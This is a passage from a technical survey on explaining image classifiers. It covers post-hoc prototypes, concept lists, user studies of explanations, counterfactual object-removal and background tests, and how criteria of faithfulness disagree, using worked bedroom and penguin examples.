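The same researchers also fitted a list to a classifier whose method they knew, a concept bottleneck model that computes a bird's species from named attributes. They used the annotators' labels to predict the model's answers and matched 29.4 per cent of them, compared with 26.6 per cent for an ordinary network without concepts. On average, only two of the ten most important attributes on a species' fitted list were also among the ten most important in the model itself. Some mismatch was to be expected, because bird annotations are noisy and weight can shift between attributes that occur together without changing the predictions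 much. Even so, the fitted lists gave little indication of whether a classifier was built on named concepts.

### Prototype pictures added after training

Researchers can also attach prototype pictures to a finished classifier. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, do this without changing any of its predictions. In many networks, the last steps average each channel over the grid, which gives a vector v, and multiply v by a matrix of weights A. EPIC inserts an invertible matrix U, which mixes the channels into new ones, and undoes the mixing in the final weights:

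A v = (A U⁻¹)(U v)

Suppose two channels have the values 3 and 1, and a class gives them weights of 2 and 1. Its score is 6 + 1 = 7. If U replaces the first channel with the sum of both, the values become 4 and 1, the corrected weights are 2 and −1, and the score is still 8 − 1 = 7. The label cannot change, but the second channel now counts against the class instead of for it. The example images can change too, because EPIC illustrates each channel with the five training images that activate it most, and these may differ between the sum and the original channel.

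EPIC chooses U by training it to raise the purity of all the channels while the rest of the network stays frozen. A channel's *purity* is its value at the grid position where it is strongest, divided by the length of the whole vector at that position. For a vector (3, 4), the purity of the second channel is 0.8. Purity reaches 1 when no other channel is active at that position. In one example, of a blue jay, the pictures looked like random images before this training and like matching features of birds afterwards.

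The classifier was the same before and after, so the coherence of the pictures comes partly from the search for coherence. But the search can't create new features, and Carretero and colleagues point out that the prototypes of such methods can't be better than the features the network has already learned. A coherent set of pictures therefore shows that the latent space contains a direction shared by similar-looking images. It doesn't show that the classifier compares new photographs with those images, and this classifier doesn't, because it stores none of them.

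*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) instead splits the weight vector of each class into several prototypes that add up to it exactly. Many splits are possible. For example, the vector (4, 2) is the sum of (4, 0) and (0, 2), and also of (3, −1) and (1, 3). Tan and colleagues begin with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds the features only by adding components, because it tends to produce parts, such as a bird's head and wing. They then scale the parts and distribute the remainder among them so that the total is exact. Another factorisation could have given the same scores with different pictures.

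An ordinary network may not even need an addition to count as a prototype network. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, prove this for networks that end with averaging and a linear layer. Since averaging and multiplication can swap places,

score of class j = average over all patches h of (h · c_j)

where c_j is the weight vector of the class. If c_j is called a prototype and the product a similarity, the network compares every patch with one prototype per class. The description is correct, but it fits so many networks that it says little about any of them.

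Boubekki and Clemmensen, who gave the proof, also found that these weight vectors are poor prototypes. On birds, the cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and its images averaged only 0.51, compared with 0.93 for the class mean. They then replaced the linear layer with five typical points per class and assigned each image to the class of the nearest point. Accuracy fell only from 79.1 to 78.6 per cent. The same features therefore work almost equally well in a weighted sum and in a comparison with typical cases, but a reader who saw explanations from only one version would not guess this.

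*ProDG* (2026) needs no training images. It uses an image generator to make synthetic prototype pictures from the weights of a frozen classifier. The appearance of those pictures must depend partly on the generator, which had no role in the classifier's decision.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, makes the general point that choosing an explanation method also determines which explanations are possible, and so the form of the answer. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. Several explanation methods have a similar flaw, because they return plausible results for networks with random weights. The paper recommends running any method on such a network as a control. If the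 control produces equally good explanations, the method's explanations of the trained network reveal nothing about what the network learned in training.

### Prototypes and concepts that enter the computation

When a classifier has built-in prototypes or concepts, the form of its explanation reveals something about its method, because ProtoPNet uses its similarities to decide the label and a concept bottleneck model uses its concept values. The explanation doesn't show how the earlier layers produced those numbers, and the pictures can be a poor guide to that, as with the network that recognised birds using car prototypes.

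A correct explanation can also be too short. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented network for two species of penguin. The network has five prototypes, but its explanation shows only the one with the highest similarity.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
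|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Score for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

Both images have the same explanation, "royal beak, similarity 8", but the network labels image 1 a royal penguin and image 2 an emperor penguin. The explanation is true in each case, but it doesn't account for the label.

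Soria and colleagues then calculated how many prototypes a sheet must list before the label is certain. They listed prototypes in order of similarity, starting with the highest, and assumed that each unlisted prototype could have any similarity between zero and the lowest one listed. For ProtoPNets trained on real images, the average was 239 prototypes for birds, 78 for pets, 25 for cars and 9 for handwritten digits, so a sheet with the ten strongest prototypes was usually too short, except for digits. Bird photographs that the network labelled wrongly needed 352 prototypes on average, compared with 217 for those it labelled correctly.

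This standard is strict because it covers every combination of unlisted values, including many that no photograph would produce, so a shorter list may often be enough in practice. But 10 is far fewer than 239, and a reader who sees ten matching patches can't tell how much the others contributed.

### What ten ordinary bedrooms can prove

How much an example supports one account of a classifier over another depends on how probable the example is under each. In the form of odds,

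odds after = odds before × P(examples | object account) / P(examples | other account)

If an explanation method can list only objects, it will list objects with probability 1 whether the classifier decides by resemblance or by objects. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the fact that the explanation lists objects doesn't change the odds between the two accounts.

The pictures themselves are slightly better evidence of the method. Imagine one classifier that calls a room a bedroom only if it finds a bed, and another that ignores beds and goes by the carpet and the light. Suppose that 95 per cent of bedrooms contain a bed, and that we are shown ten randomly chosen bedrooms that the classifier labelled correctly, all with beds. The probability of this is 1 with the bed-finding classifier and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, with the other. The ten examples therefore favour the bed-finding classifier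 by about 1.7 to 1. Someone who thought both equally likely at the start should now put the chance of the bed-finding classifier at 63 per cent.

Additional examples of the same kind add evidence slowly. It takes 45 bedrooms with beds to reach 10 to 1, assuming the examples are independent. Forty-five photographs from one hotel chain would be much weaker evidence.

Unusual pictures are worth more, because the two classifiers treat them differently. If both make occasional mistakes, their chances of answering "bedroom" might be these:

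| Picture | Bed-finding classifier | Carpet-and-light classifier | If the answer is "bedroom" | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom without a bed | 5% | 90% | 18 to 1 for carpet and light | 9.5 to 1 for beds |
| Bed shop | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for beds | 4.5 to 1 for carpet and light |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Whichever way the classifier answers, one picture of either kind gives more evidence than the ten ordinary bedrooms. The weak point is the pair of accounts being compared, because a real bed shop also has pillows, lamps and perhaps a carpet. If the second classifier responded to those, it would say "bedroom" much more often than 10 per cent of the time, and the shop would be less useful for telling the two apart.

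### One network, two probe datasets

Fitted explanations depend on the probe dataset as well as on the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed this by explaining the same scene classifier twice with the same method. Only the labelled images differed. One set came from ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 images, and the other from Pascal, with 10,103. These are the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
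|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

The ADE20k and Pascal lists for the hockey arena are explanations of the same network. Someone who saw only the ADE20k list would think the network reasoned sensibly about objects, but the Pascal list makes its reasoning look confused.

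Part of the disagreement comes from what the collections contain. If few images in a collection have a labelled ice rink, a fit can hardly use ice rinks. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of those from ADE20k, which may be why an explanation for cornfields included dogs. Images that count as bedrooms in Pascal often show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room. Neither collection closely matches the network's training photographs. When the researchers refitted the network's last layer to reproduce the network's own predictions, it reproduced 75.7 per cent of them on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal.

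"Bed" is the only concept on both bedroom lists, and it also comes first on the 37-concept sheet. This is mild evidence that beds, or something that appears with them, matter to the network. The cup, the tapestry and the lamp deserve less trust because the sheet, which is in the same article, lists none of them.

The disagreement extends to other explanation methods. When the researchers named 123 of the network's units with each collection, about half got very different names. They also used each collection to compute a direction in the latent space for each of 32 concepts, chosen to separate images with the concept from images without it. The directions worked well on each collection, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, which makes them nearly perpendicular. Either direction for "rock", for example, could be taken as the network's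 representation of that concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *non-identifiability*, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well.

### What people conclude from explanations

A good explanation should at least help people predict what the classifier will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, who were shown photographs and asked which of four scene labels the network had given each one. Some participants had a list of weighted concepts for each label and ticked the concepts they could find in the photograph. Others saw ten example images for each label. Each participant judged ten photographs, except those with the longest lists, who judged five.

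| Explanation | Correct label | Seconds per photograph (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 46.2 |
| 10 example images | 60.0% | 11.6 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent, so both kinds of explanation were useful. The difference between 64.8 and 60.0 per cent could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 8 points. Each of these two groups had 25 people, and their scores varied widely.

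The comparison also favoured the concepts in two ways. The researchers computed the figures for concept lists from the ticks, taking the label whose list then had the highest total. They also used only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the network's own answer. Anyone who found every concept was therefore certain to score 100 per cent, but there was no such guarantee for the example images. The lists lost their advantage because people overlooked concepts, finding 71.7 per cent of those present in a photograph when the explanations used 8 concepts and 56.8 per cent when they used 32.

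People predicted a network's answers about equally well from explanations in words and in pictures, so a correct prediction is not evidence that they understood its method. A bedroom resembles other bedrooms and also contains a bed, so either kind of explanation leads to the right label most of the time.

Kim and colleagues examined whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. In their HIVE project, they ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for the network's answer, but no class names, and judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how often they believed the answer when the photograph was of a bird. GradCAM and BagNet explain an answer with a heat map of the regions that supported it. The last row comes from a separate study, in which Borycki and colleagues asked 60 people a similar question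 about EPIC.

| Explanation | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% | 0.87 |

The ratio measures how much the odds that an answer is correct change when an explanation persuades someone to believe it. The odds rise by a factor of 1.37 with ProtoPNet and hardly change with ProtoTree. With EPIC, people were slightly more likely to believe a wrong answer than a correct one, though on ImageNet photographs they believed 63.7 per cent of correct answers and 55.3 per cent of wrong ones.

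Kim and colleagues use the term *confirmation bias* for people's tendency to think an answer is correct when they see an explanation for it. The tendency is clear, but the study can't show that the explanations caused it, because there was no group without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some participants may lean towards "correct" when they are unsure. The figures do show that the explanations were poor at exposing mistakes.

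People did better when they could compare explanations. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible answers to the same photograph and tried to choose the correct one. For photographs that the network had labelled correctly, they succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree and 71.2 per cent with GradCAM, which had done poorly in the first task. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

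Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE did not show prototype explanations as the networks use them. Kim and colleagues, who ran HIVE, hid the similarity values, sorted the prototypes by class, and asked for fine-grained ratings, which vary widely between people. They had simplified the explanations after pilot studies, because a full ProtoPNet sheet for one answer has ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, scores and weights. HIVE's results therefore apply more to the pictures than to the full sheet. But most readers look at the pictures, and participants' ratings of how similar the matched patches were were not significantly related to ProtoPNet's scores.

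### Chosen examples

The calculation with ten bedrooms assumed that they were drawn at random. Published examples are usually selected, which makes them weaker evidence. An explanation method that reveals nothing about the network might still produce a sensible-looking explanation for one photograph in five, while an accurate method would produce one every time. A sensible explanation for a single random photograph would then favour the accurate method by 5 to 1. If the researchers instead looked at ten photographs and published the best explanation, the uninformative method would have a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, of producing at least one sensible explanation. The published example would then favour the accurate method by only 1.1 to 1.

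Examples can be unrepresentative without any dishonesty, because authors like clear illustrations, and a bedroom is a very clear one. In the *ELUDE* experiments, the network gave 121 of its 365 scene labels to more than 25 images each. The sum of object labels reproduced more than 80 per cent of the cases for only eight of those labels. Bedroom, bathroom and kitchen were among the eight, so the "bedroom" sheet shows object lists at their best. For 46 labels, including "arcade" and "berth", the sum reproduced none of the cases.

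Some explanation methods select examples automatically. EPIC, for example, shows only the images that activate each channel most strongly. A random sample of photographs, including failures, would be more informative, though less attractive.

Selection weakens a counterexample much less. One bedless room labelled "bedroom" refutes the claim that a network uses that label only when there is a bed, even if a critic searched thousands of photographs to find the room. The search matters only for estimating how often such cases occur. Likewise, the one pair of penguins is enough to refute the idea that a strong match with a royal beak guarantees the label "royal penguin".

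A single example can also expose a bad prototype. If a built-in prototype for a bird species shows only branches and the network gives it a positive weight, we have reason to doubt that the network relies on the bird alone, provided the box is in the right place. If the prototypes were added after training, a different mixture of the channels might remove the branches from the sheet, which is worth checking.

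Examples are most often useful for suggesting what to test. *ELUDE* used a few unnamed numbers from the network's features to account for what the object labels had missed, then examined the images with the highest and lowest values to find out what each number stood for. One number was highest for buildings that looked like castles. Others seemed to pick out bowling alleys, golf courses and shop windows. None of these was on the list of labels, and it would have been hard to think of them all in advance. But photographs of castles also contain stone, towers and a lot of sky, and the images alone can't show which of these the network was using.

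## Which experiments can tell the two kinds of reasoning apart?

Testing whether a network relies on a castle's towers or on the sky behind them requires changing one and keeping the other the same. A *counterfactual image* is a copy of a picture with only one thing changed. The difference between a classifier's scores for the original and the copy is the effect of that change.

### Four pictures of a bed and a room

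A basic version of the test needs four pictures. Suppose that one classifier goes by the setting and another by objects, and that they give these invented probabilities for "bedroom":

| Picture | Goes by the setting | Goes by objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a bed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same bedroom, bed removed | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Bed in a warehouse | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Empty warehouse | 0.02 | 0.02 |

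The two classifiers are easy to tell apart using the middle two pictures, but impossible to tell apart using the first or last. Most published examples are like the first picture.

The average effect of the bed is the difference it makes in the bedroom and in the warehouse, divided by two:

by setting: ((0.95 − 0.90) + (0.10 − 0.02)) / 2 = 0.065

by objects: ((0.95 − 0.15) + (0.80 − 0.02)) / 2 = 0.79

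The effect of the setting is the difference in a classifier's output between the bedroom and the warehouse, calculated once with the bed and once without. The two differences average 0.865 for the first classifier and 0.14 for the second.

Real classifiers may well fall in between, and then the averages can mislead. A classifier that needs both the bed and the room might give 0.95 with both, 0.10 with either alone and 0.02 with neither. One that accepts either might give 0.95 with both, 0.90 with either alone and 0.02 with neither. The bed and the setting each have an average effect of 0.465 in both classifiers. But in the first, the bed adds 0.85 in the bedroom and 0.08 in the warehouse, while in the second it adds 0.05 in the bedroom and 0.88 in the warehouse. All four numbers are worth reporting, because someone who only removed the bed from the bedroom would conclude that the second classifier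 ignores beds.

The test separates the bed from its setting, much as the part-swap test separated a bird's head from the rest of the bird. It doesn't show how the classifier recognizes the bed, because a prototype network that compares pillows with a stored pillow would also lose its evidence when the bed disappears. Replacing the bed with one that looks very different, such as a bunk bed, would help show this, because a good detector for the whole category should lose less evidence than a network that compares the bed with one stored patch. Adding more beds would show whether their number matters.

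### Taking the bed away

The best way to make the second picture is to physically remove the bed from the room. For *ObjectDrop* (2024), professional photographers did this with smaller objects. They put a camera on a tripod, photographed a scene, removed one object and photographed the scene again, keeping the lighting and everything else the same. They collected 2,500 such pairs.

Researchers usually remove objects from photographs by *inpainting*. A program outlines the object and widens the outline slightly, so that no edge remains, and a separate network fills the hole to match the surroundings. Inpainting a bed is meant to leave a normal picture of a room without one, whereas blacking it out, as in the tests of named concepts, leaves a black shape that ordinary photographs don't contain. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) used inpainting to remove objects from around the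 thing to be recognised, and found that this significantly changed the predictions of classification and segmentation networks.

Inpainting may leave a smear or a visible edge, and the classifier may respond to that. A useful control is to inpaint an equally large patch of bare wall or carpet, which should not change the score.

Traces of a removed object can also remain outside its outline. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared three removal tools on road scenes. Five people rated how well each tool removed shadows, reflections and other side effects, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best tool averaged 4.67, and the other two averaged 3.44 and 3.21. The researchers still checked every edited picture and discarded those that showed signs of the object, such as the red glare of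 a removed car's tail light. In a bedroom picture, the bed's reflection might remain in a wardrobe mirror.

The third problem is that an inpainting network fills a hole with whatever its training makes likely there, so it may replace the bed with a sofa or another bed. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that when a network filled in the background around a bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the scenery. The results looked realistic when the network instead removed the bird and filled the hole from the background. This suggests making the third picture by pasting the bed into a photograph of a real warehouse, rather than having a network paint a warehouse around the bed.

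Even with good edits, we may learn little from removing one object. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from 210 road scenes and measured how far each removal shifted the path that a driving model planned. They ran the model three times with different random seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by their effect. Only 5.7 per cent of the objects kept the same rank in all three runs, and about 40 per cent of those in the top three stayed there. The pictures were the same in every run, so at least part of this instability came from randomness in the model's output, though Panda and colleagues take it as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. An ordinary scene classifier gives a picture the same score every time. The inpainting can still vary, so it makes sense to fill each hole several times and average the scores.

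### Checking the edits with a second inpainting model

Wen and colleagues made the most thorough checks. Their measure, *counterfactual semantic saliency*, is the amount by which removing an object changes a description of the scene. A vision-language model describes the original picture five times and the edited one five times. Another network turns each description into a vector, and

saliency of object = 1 − average cosine similarity over the 25 pairs of descriptions

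The researchers removed three to six objects from each of 307 scenes, which gave 1,306 edited pictures, and 227 people described the same pictures. If the descriptions before and after an object's removal have an average similarity of 0.8, the object scores 0.2.

When the researchers split the human answers into two groups, the groups agreed on the most important object in 73 per cent of scenes. The 19 models picked the object people found most important in only 57 to 65 per cent. One scene contained a fishing rod and a large white bird. When the rod was removed, people stopped describing fishing equipment and described rubbish instead. All 19 models missed the rod's importance. Besides favouring large and central objects, the models relied more than people did on an object's contrast and less on whether it was a person. Only the difference in sensitivity to size was clearly associated with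 a model's disagreement with people.

Quirks in how the inpainting model fills in images could have produced these results. The researchers had used Nano Banana 2, a diffusion model, so they remade all 1,306 pictures with MAT, an older kind of network that fills in images differently and leaves more visible flaws. The gap between people and models remained, and so did all four differences in what they responded to.

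They also checked for changes outside the outlines. In one picture, removing a television had also removed its pink glow from the wall. Such changes correlated only weakly with object size (−0.17), and 18 of the 19 models were about as sensitive to them as people were, so these changes can't explain why the models depended so much on size.

These checks make the comparison with people quite secure. They are less reassuring about any single picture, because two inpainting models can fill a gap in the same way, such as by putting a bed between two bedside tables. The method also has limits for studying bedrooms. It leaves out the background and discards any object that covers more than 30 per cent of the picture, as many beds do. It compares only the first two of the four pictures, so it doesn't measure what the object contributes elsewhere. Some models described an object that had been removed,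 or inferred from other clues what was missing. A small saliency score can therefore mean that the rest of the room was enough without the object.

### Moving the object to another background

The other half of the design tests the object without its room. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, showed two vision-language models a single object on plain grey and asked which of eight kinds of scene, such as a bedroom, kitchen or coast, it came from. The models were right 96.2 and 97.0 per cent of the time with the full picture, and 58.6 and 53.4 per cent with one object. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Most of the errors named another scene in which the object occurs, and counting those answers as correct raises both models to about 85 per cent. Objects that occur mainly in one kind of scene were the most useful.

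One object provides a good deal of evidence, though far less than the whole image. The setting can't account for all of the remaining loss, because the grey also covered every other object in the room.

Vilas and colleagues also asked the models to name the object. One model still chose the right scene in 41.8 per cent of the cases where it named the object wrongly, and the other did so in 31.0 per cent. So choosing the right scene doesn't always depend on naming the object correctly, although a model can respond to a stove's knobs and burners and still pick the wrong word.

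Other studies keep the object and vary the background, but ask the network to name the object. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 networks on objects from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Removing the background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was painted out instead, six representative networks still named it correctly from the background in 13.3 per cent of cases, over a hundred times the rate for guessing. The researchers also pasted objects onto other backgrounds, and accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related.

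Bersch and colleagues measured how related two categories are by the similarity of their weights in trained classifiers. When they used distances from a dictionary of word meanings instead, the curve looked different. On some backgrounds, mostly places made or used by people, accuracy even rose with distance.

One vision transformer sometimes gave the wrong answer even though many of its vectors for single patches pointed to the right object. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. A network can thus contain good evidence of an object and make little use of it. Removing units from the network or beds from the images can test for this.

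Pasting can itself confuse a classifier. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, controls for this by pasting each object back onto its own background and excluding any classifier whose number of correct answers changes by more than 8 in 800. Six of 20 classifiers failed this check on one set of photographs. The check detects only net changes, so a classifier that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others passes.

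Li used one group of classifiers to find the hardest way of pairing eight kinds of object with eight backgrounds, then tested a second group on new photographs. Among the 14 that passed the check, accuracy was 50.3 per cent with random pairings and 43.7 per cent with the hardest one. A few combinations caused most of the difference. In the first group, putting airplanes in front of buildings instead of plain grey lowered accuracy by 51 points, while putting them in front of clouds lowered it by 4. Dogs were almost equally easy to recognise on every background. So a result for a bed in a warehouse may not hold for a sink in a warehouse or a bed in a forest.

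These networks learned to name objects, and they still used the background. It would be surprising if networks trained to name scenes ignored it.

### Keeping the objects and changing their appearance

*Style transfer* redraws a picture in another style, such as a watercolour, and is meant to keep the objects and their positions. If a classifier compares the surface appearance of patches with that of stored photographs, its scores should fall on the redrawn pictures, but they should fall less if it recognises beds in any style.

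The edit is difficult to do cleanly. *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) points out that there is no sharp line between appearance and content. Gradually darkening an object changes its appearance, but eventually hides parts of it. Redrawing a picture can also move or delete objects. *Domain Generalization for Style-Debiased Object Detection via Label-Consistent Training across Multiple Styles* (2026) describes nearly 180,000 pictures of street scenes in 20 styles, from painting to comics. The researchers compared each picture with its original by hand and remade it if an object was missing, duplicated, displaced or deformed.

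Edited images give different results depending on the kind of edit. In a *cue-conflict* image, an object has the shape of one category and the texture of another, like a bed covered in tree bark. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly classify these images by texture, while networks trained with guidance from language rely more on shape. By contrast, the suppression tests in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* showed no inherent preference for texture.

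The two results can both be right, because a conflict test shows which cue a network follows and a suppression test shows how accurately it classifies without one. A network could follow the bark when shape and texture disagree, yet still recognise most beds from their shape when the texture is gone. The suppression study also found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those for remote sensing relied heavily on texture. The study's edits only weaken a cue, so some texture may remain in the pictures meant to have none.

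A restyled picture of the bedroom is hard to interpret alone. If the label stays the same, the classifier doesn't need photographic texture, but it could still be using the layout, which restyling preserves. If the label changes, the reason may be that the bed detector learned only from photographs. Restyling all four pictures would be more informative, because it would show whether the bed still affects the label when none of them looks like a photograph.

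### How many matches guarantee the label?

For prototype networks, a mathematical guarantee can replace some of the editing. An *abductive latent explanation* is a list of matches such that every image whose latent vectors fit the list gets the same label. The lists of prototypes that Soria and colleagues counted are of this kind, and their invented penguin network shows how one works.

For their first image, two matches are enough. The royal beak scores 8 and the emperor's neck patch 3, and everything else scores lower. If the list gives these two in order, no other prototype can exceed 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the black back also score 3, and the royal crests score 0. The totals are then

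emperor: 10·3 + 10·3 + 7·3 = 81

royal: 5·3 + 10·8 = 95

so the label is certain. Oddly, the second match counts in favour of the other species. It belongs on the list because it limits all the matches below it. A list that guarantees a label is therefore not the same as a list of reasons for it.

A second method uses the distances between prototypes. If a patch is 0.2 from a pillow prototype, and a lamp prototype is 3 from the pillow prototype, the patch must be between 2.8 and 3.2 from the lamp prototype. Its similarity to the lamp prototype is then between about 0.09 and 0.12, so the list doesn't need to include that pair. The program adds pairs of patches and prototypes until the label is certain, then removes any pairs that aren't needed to keep it certain.

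*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends both methods to networks that don't use ordinary distance. The table gives the average number of matches needed with the ordered list.

| Network | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 |

In the Gaussian version, each prototype has a width as well as a position. PIP-Net does best on birds, partly because most of its weights are zero and none are negative. A method that uses those zeros shortens its lists to 103 matches for flowers and from 131 to 30 for pets. ProtoPool's average of 67 matches is 30 per cent of its prototypes, so it is less impressive than it looks. PIP-Net's average of 18 matches has a standard deviation of 38, so some birds need far more.

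The method based on distances between prototypes does not help with birds. In the earlier experiments, the program had to list all 98,000 pairs of patches and prototypes when ProtoPNet mislabelled a bird. In the 2026 experiments, a more precise version of the method took about 41 minutes per bird for ProtoPNet and ran out of time for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

These lists cover only the last steps of the network, so a match on the bed may still depend on the carpet and the light. The only way to test for that is to change the picture.

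### Why criteria of faithfulness disagree

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine several criteria of this kind, including two that apply when an explanation selects part of the input as the reason for an answer:

- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the score when someone removes the selected part. A large drop is good.
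- *Sufficiency* is the drop when someone keeps only the selected part. A small drop is good.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.95 for a room with a bed, a lamp and a carpet. The probability is 0.80 without the bed and 0.60 without the lamp, but 0.50 with the bed alone and 0.10 with the lamp alone. By comprehensiveness, "because of the lamp" is the better explanation, since removing the lamp lowers the probability by 0.35 and removing the bed lowers it by only 0.15. By sufficiency, "because of the bed" is better, since the probability falls by 0.45 when only the bed is kept and by 0.85 when only the lamp is.

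Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion is a flawed way of measuring what the other measures. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but highlighting a bed doesn't make a definite claim that can be checked. It could mean that the answer depends on the bed or that the bed alone would be enough to produce it. The criteria also differ in which altered inputs they compare and how they combine the results. Someone has to make these choices based on what the explanation is for. The argument covers explanations that score or select parts of the input. It doesn't directly cover lists of prototypes, though extending it to them is natural.

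Their main example is the notice that an American lender must send after refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only together, while two other factors raise it by 3 and 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect and gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice that lists the top two reasons omits them both. Yet correcting either of them would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other factor. The average effects in the four-picture test split joint effects in the same way, which is why the classifier that needs both bed and room got 0.465 for each.

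Comprehensiveness is the best measure for testing whether a classifier recognises a bedroom by its bed or its setting, provided that the edits are realistic and the test covers both. The question is whether the answer would change without the bed or without the room. Removing the bed lowers the setting-based classifier's bedroom score by 0.05 and the object-based classifier's by 0.80, while moving the bed to a warehouse lowers them by 0.85 and 0.15. If neither change lowers the score much, making both changes at once, which leaves an empty warehouse, shows whether the bed and the room can substitute for each other. Abductive explanations answer a different question because they meet a strict form of sufficiency. Three matches on a bed may guarantee the label even if the network would have given the same label without the bed.
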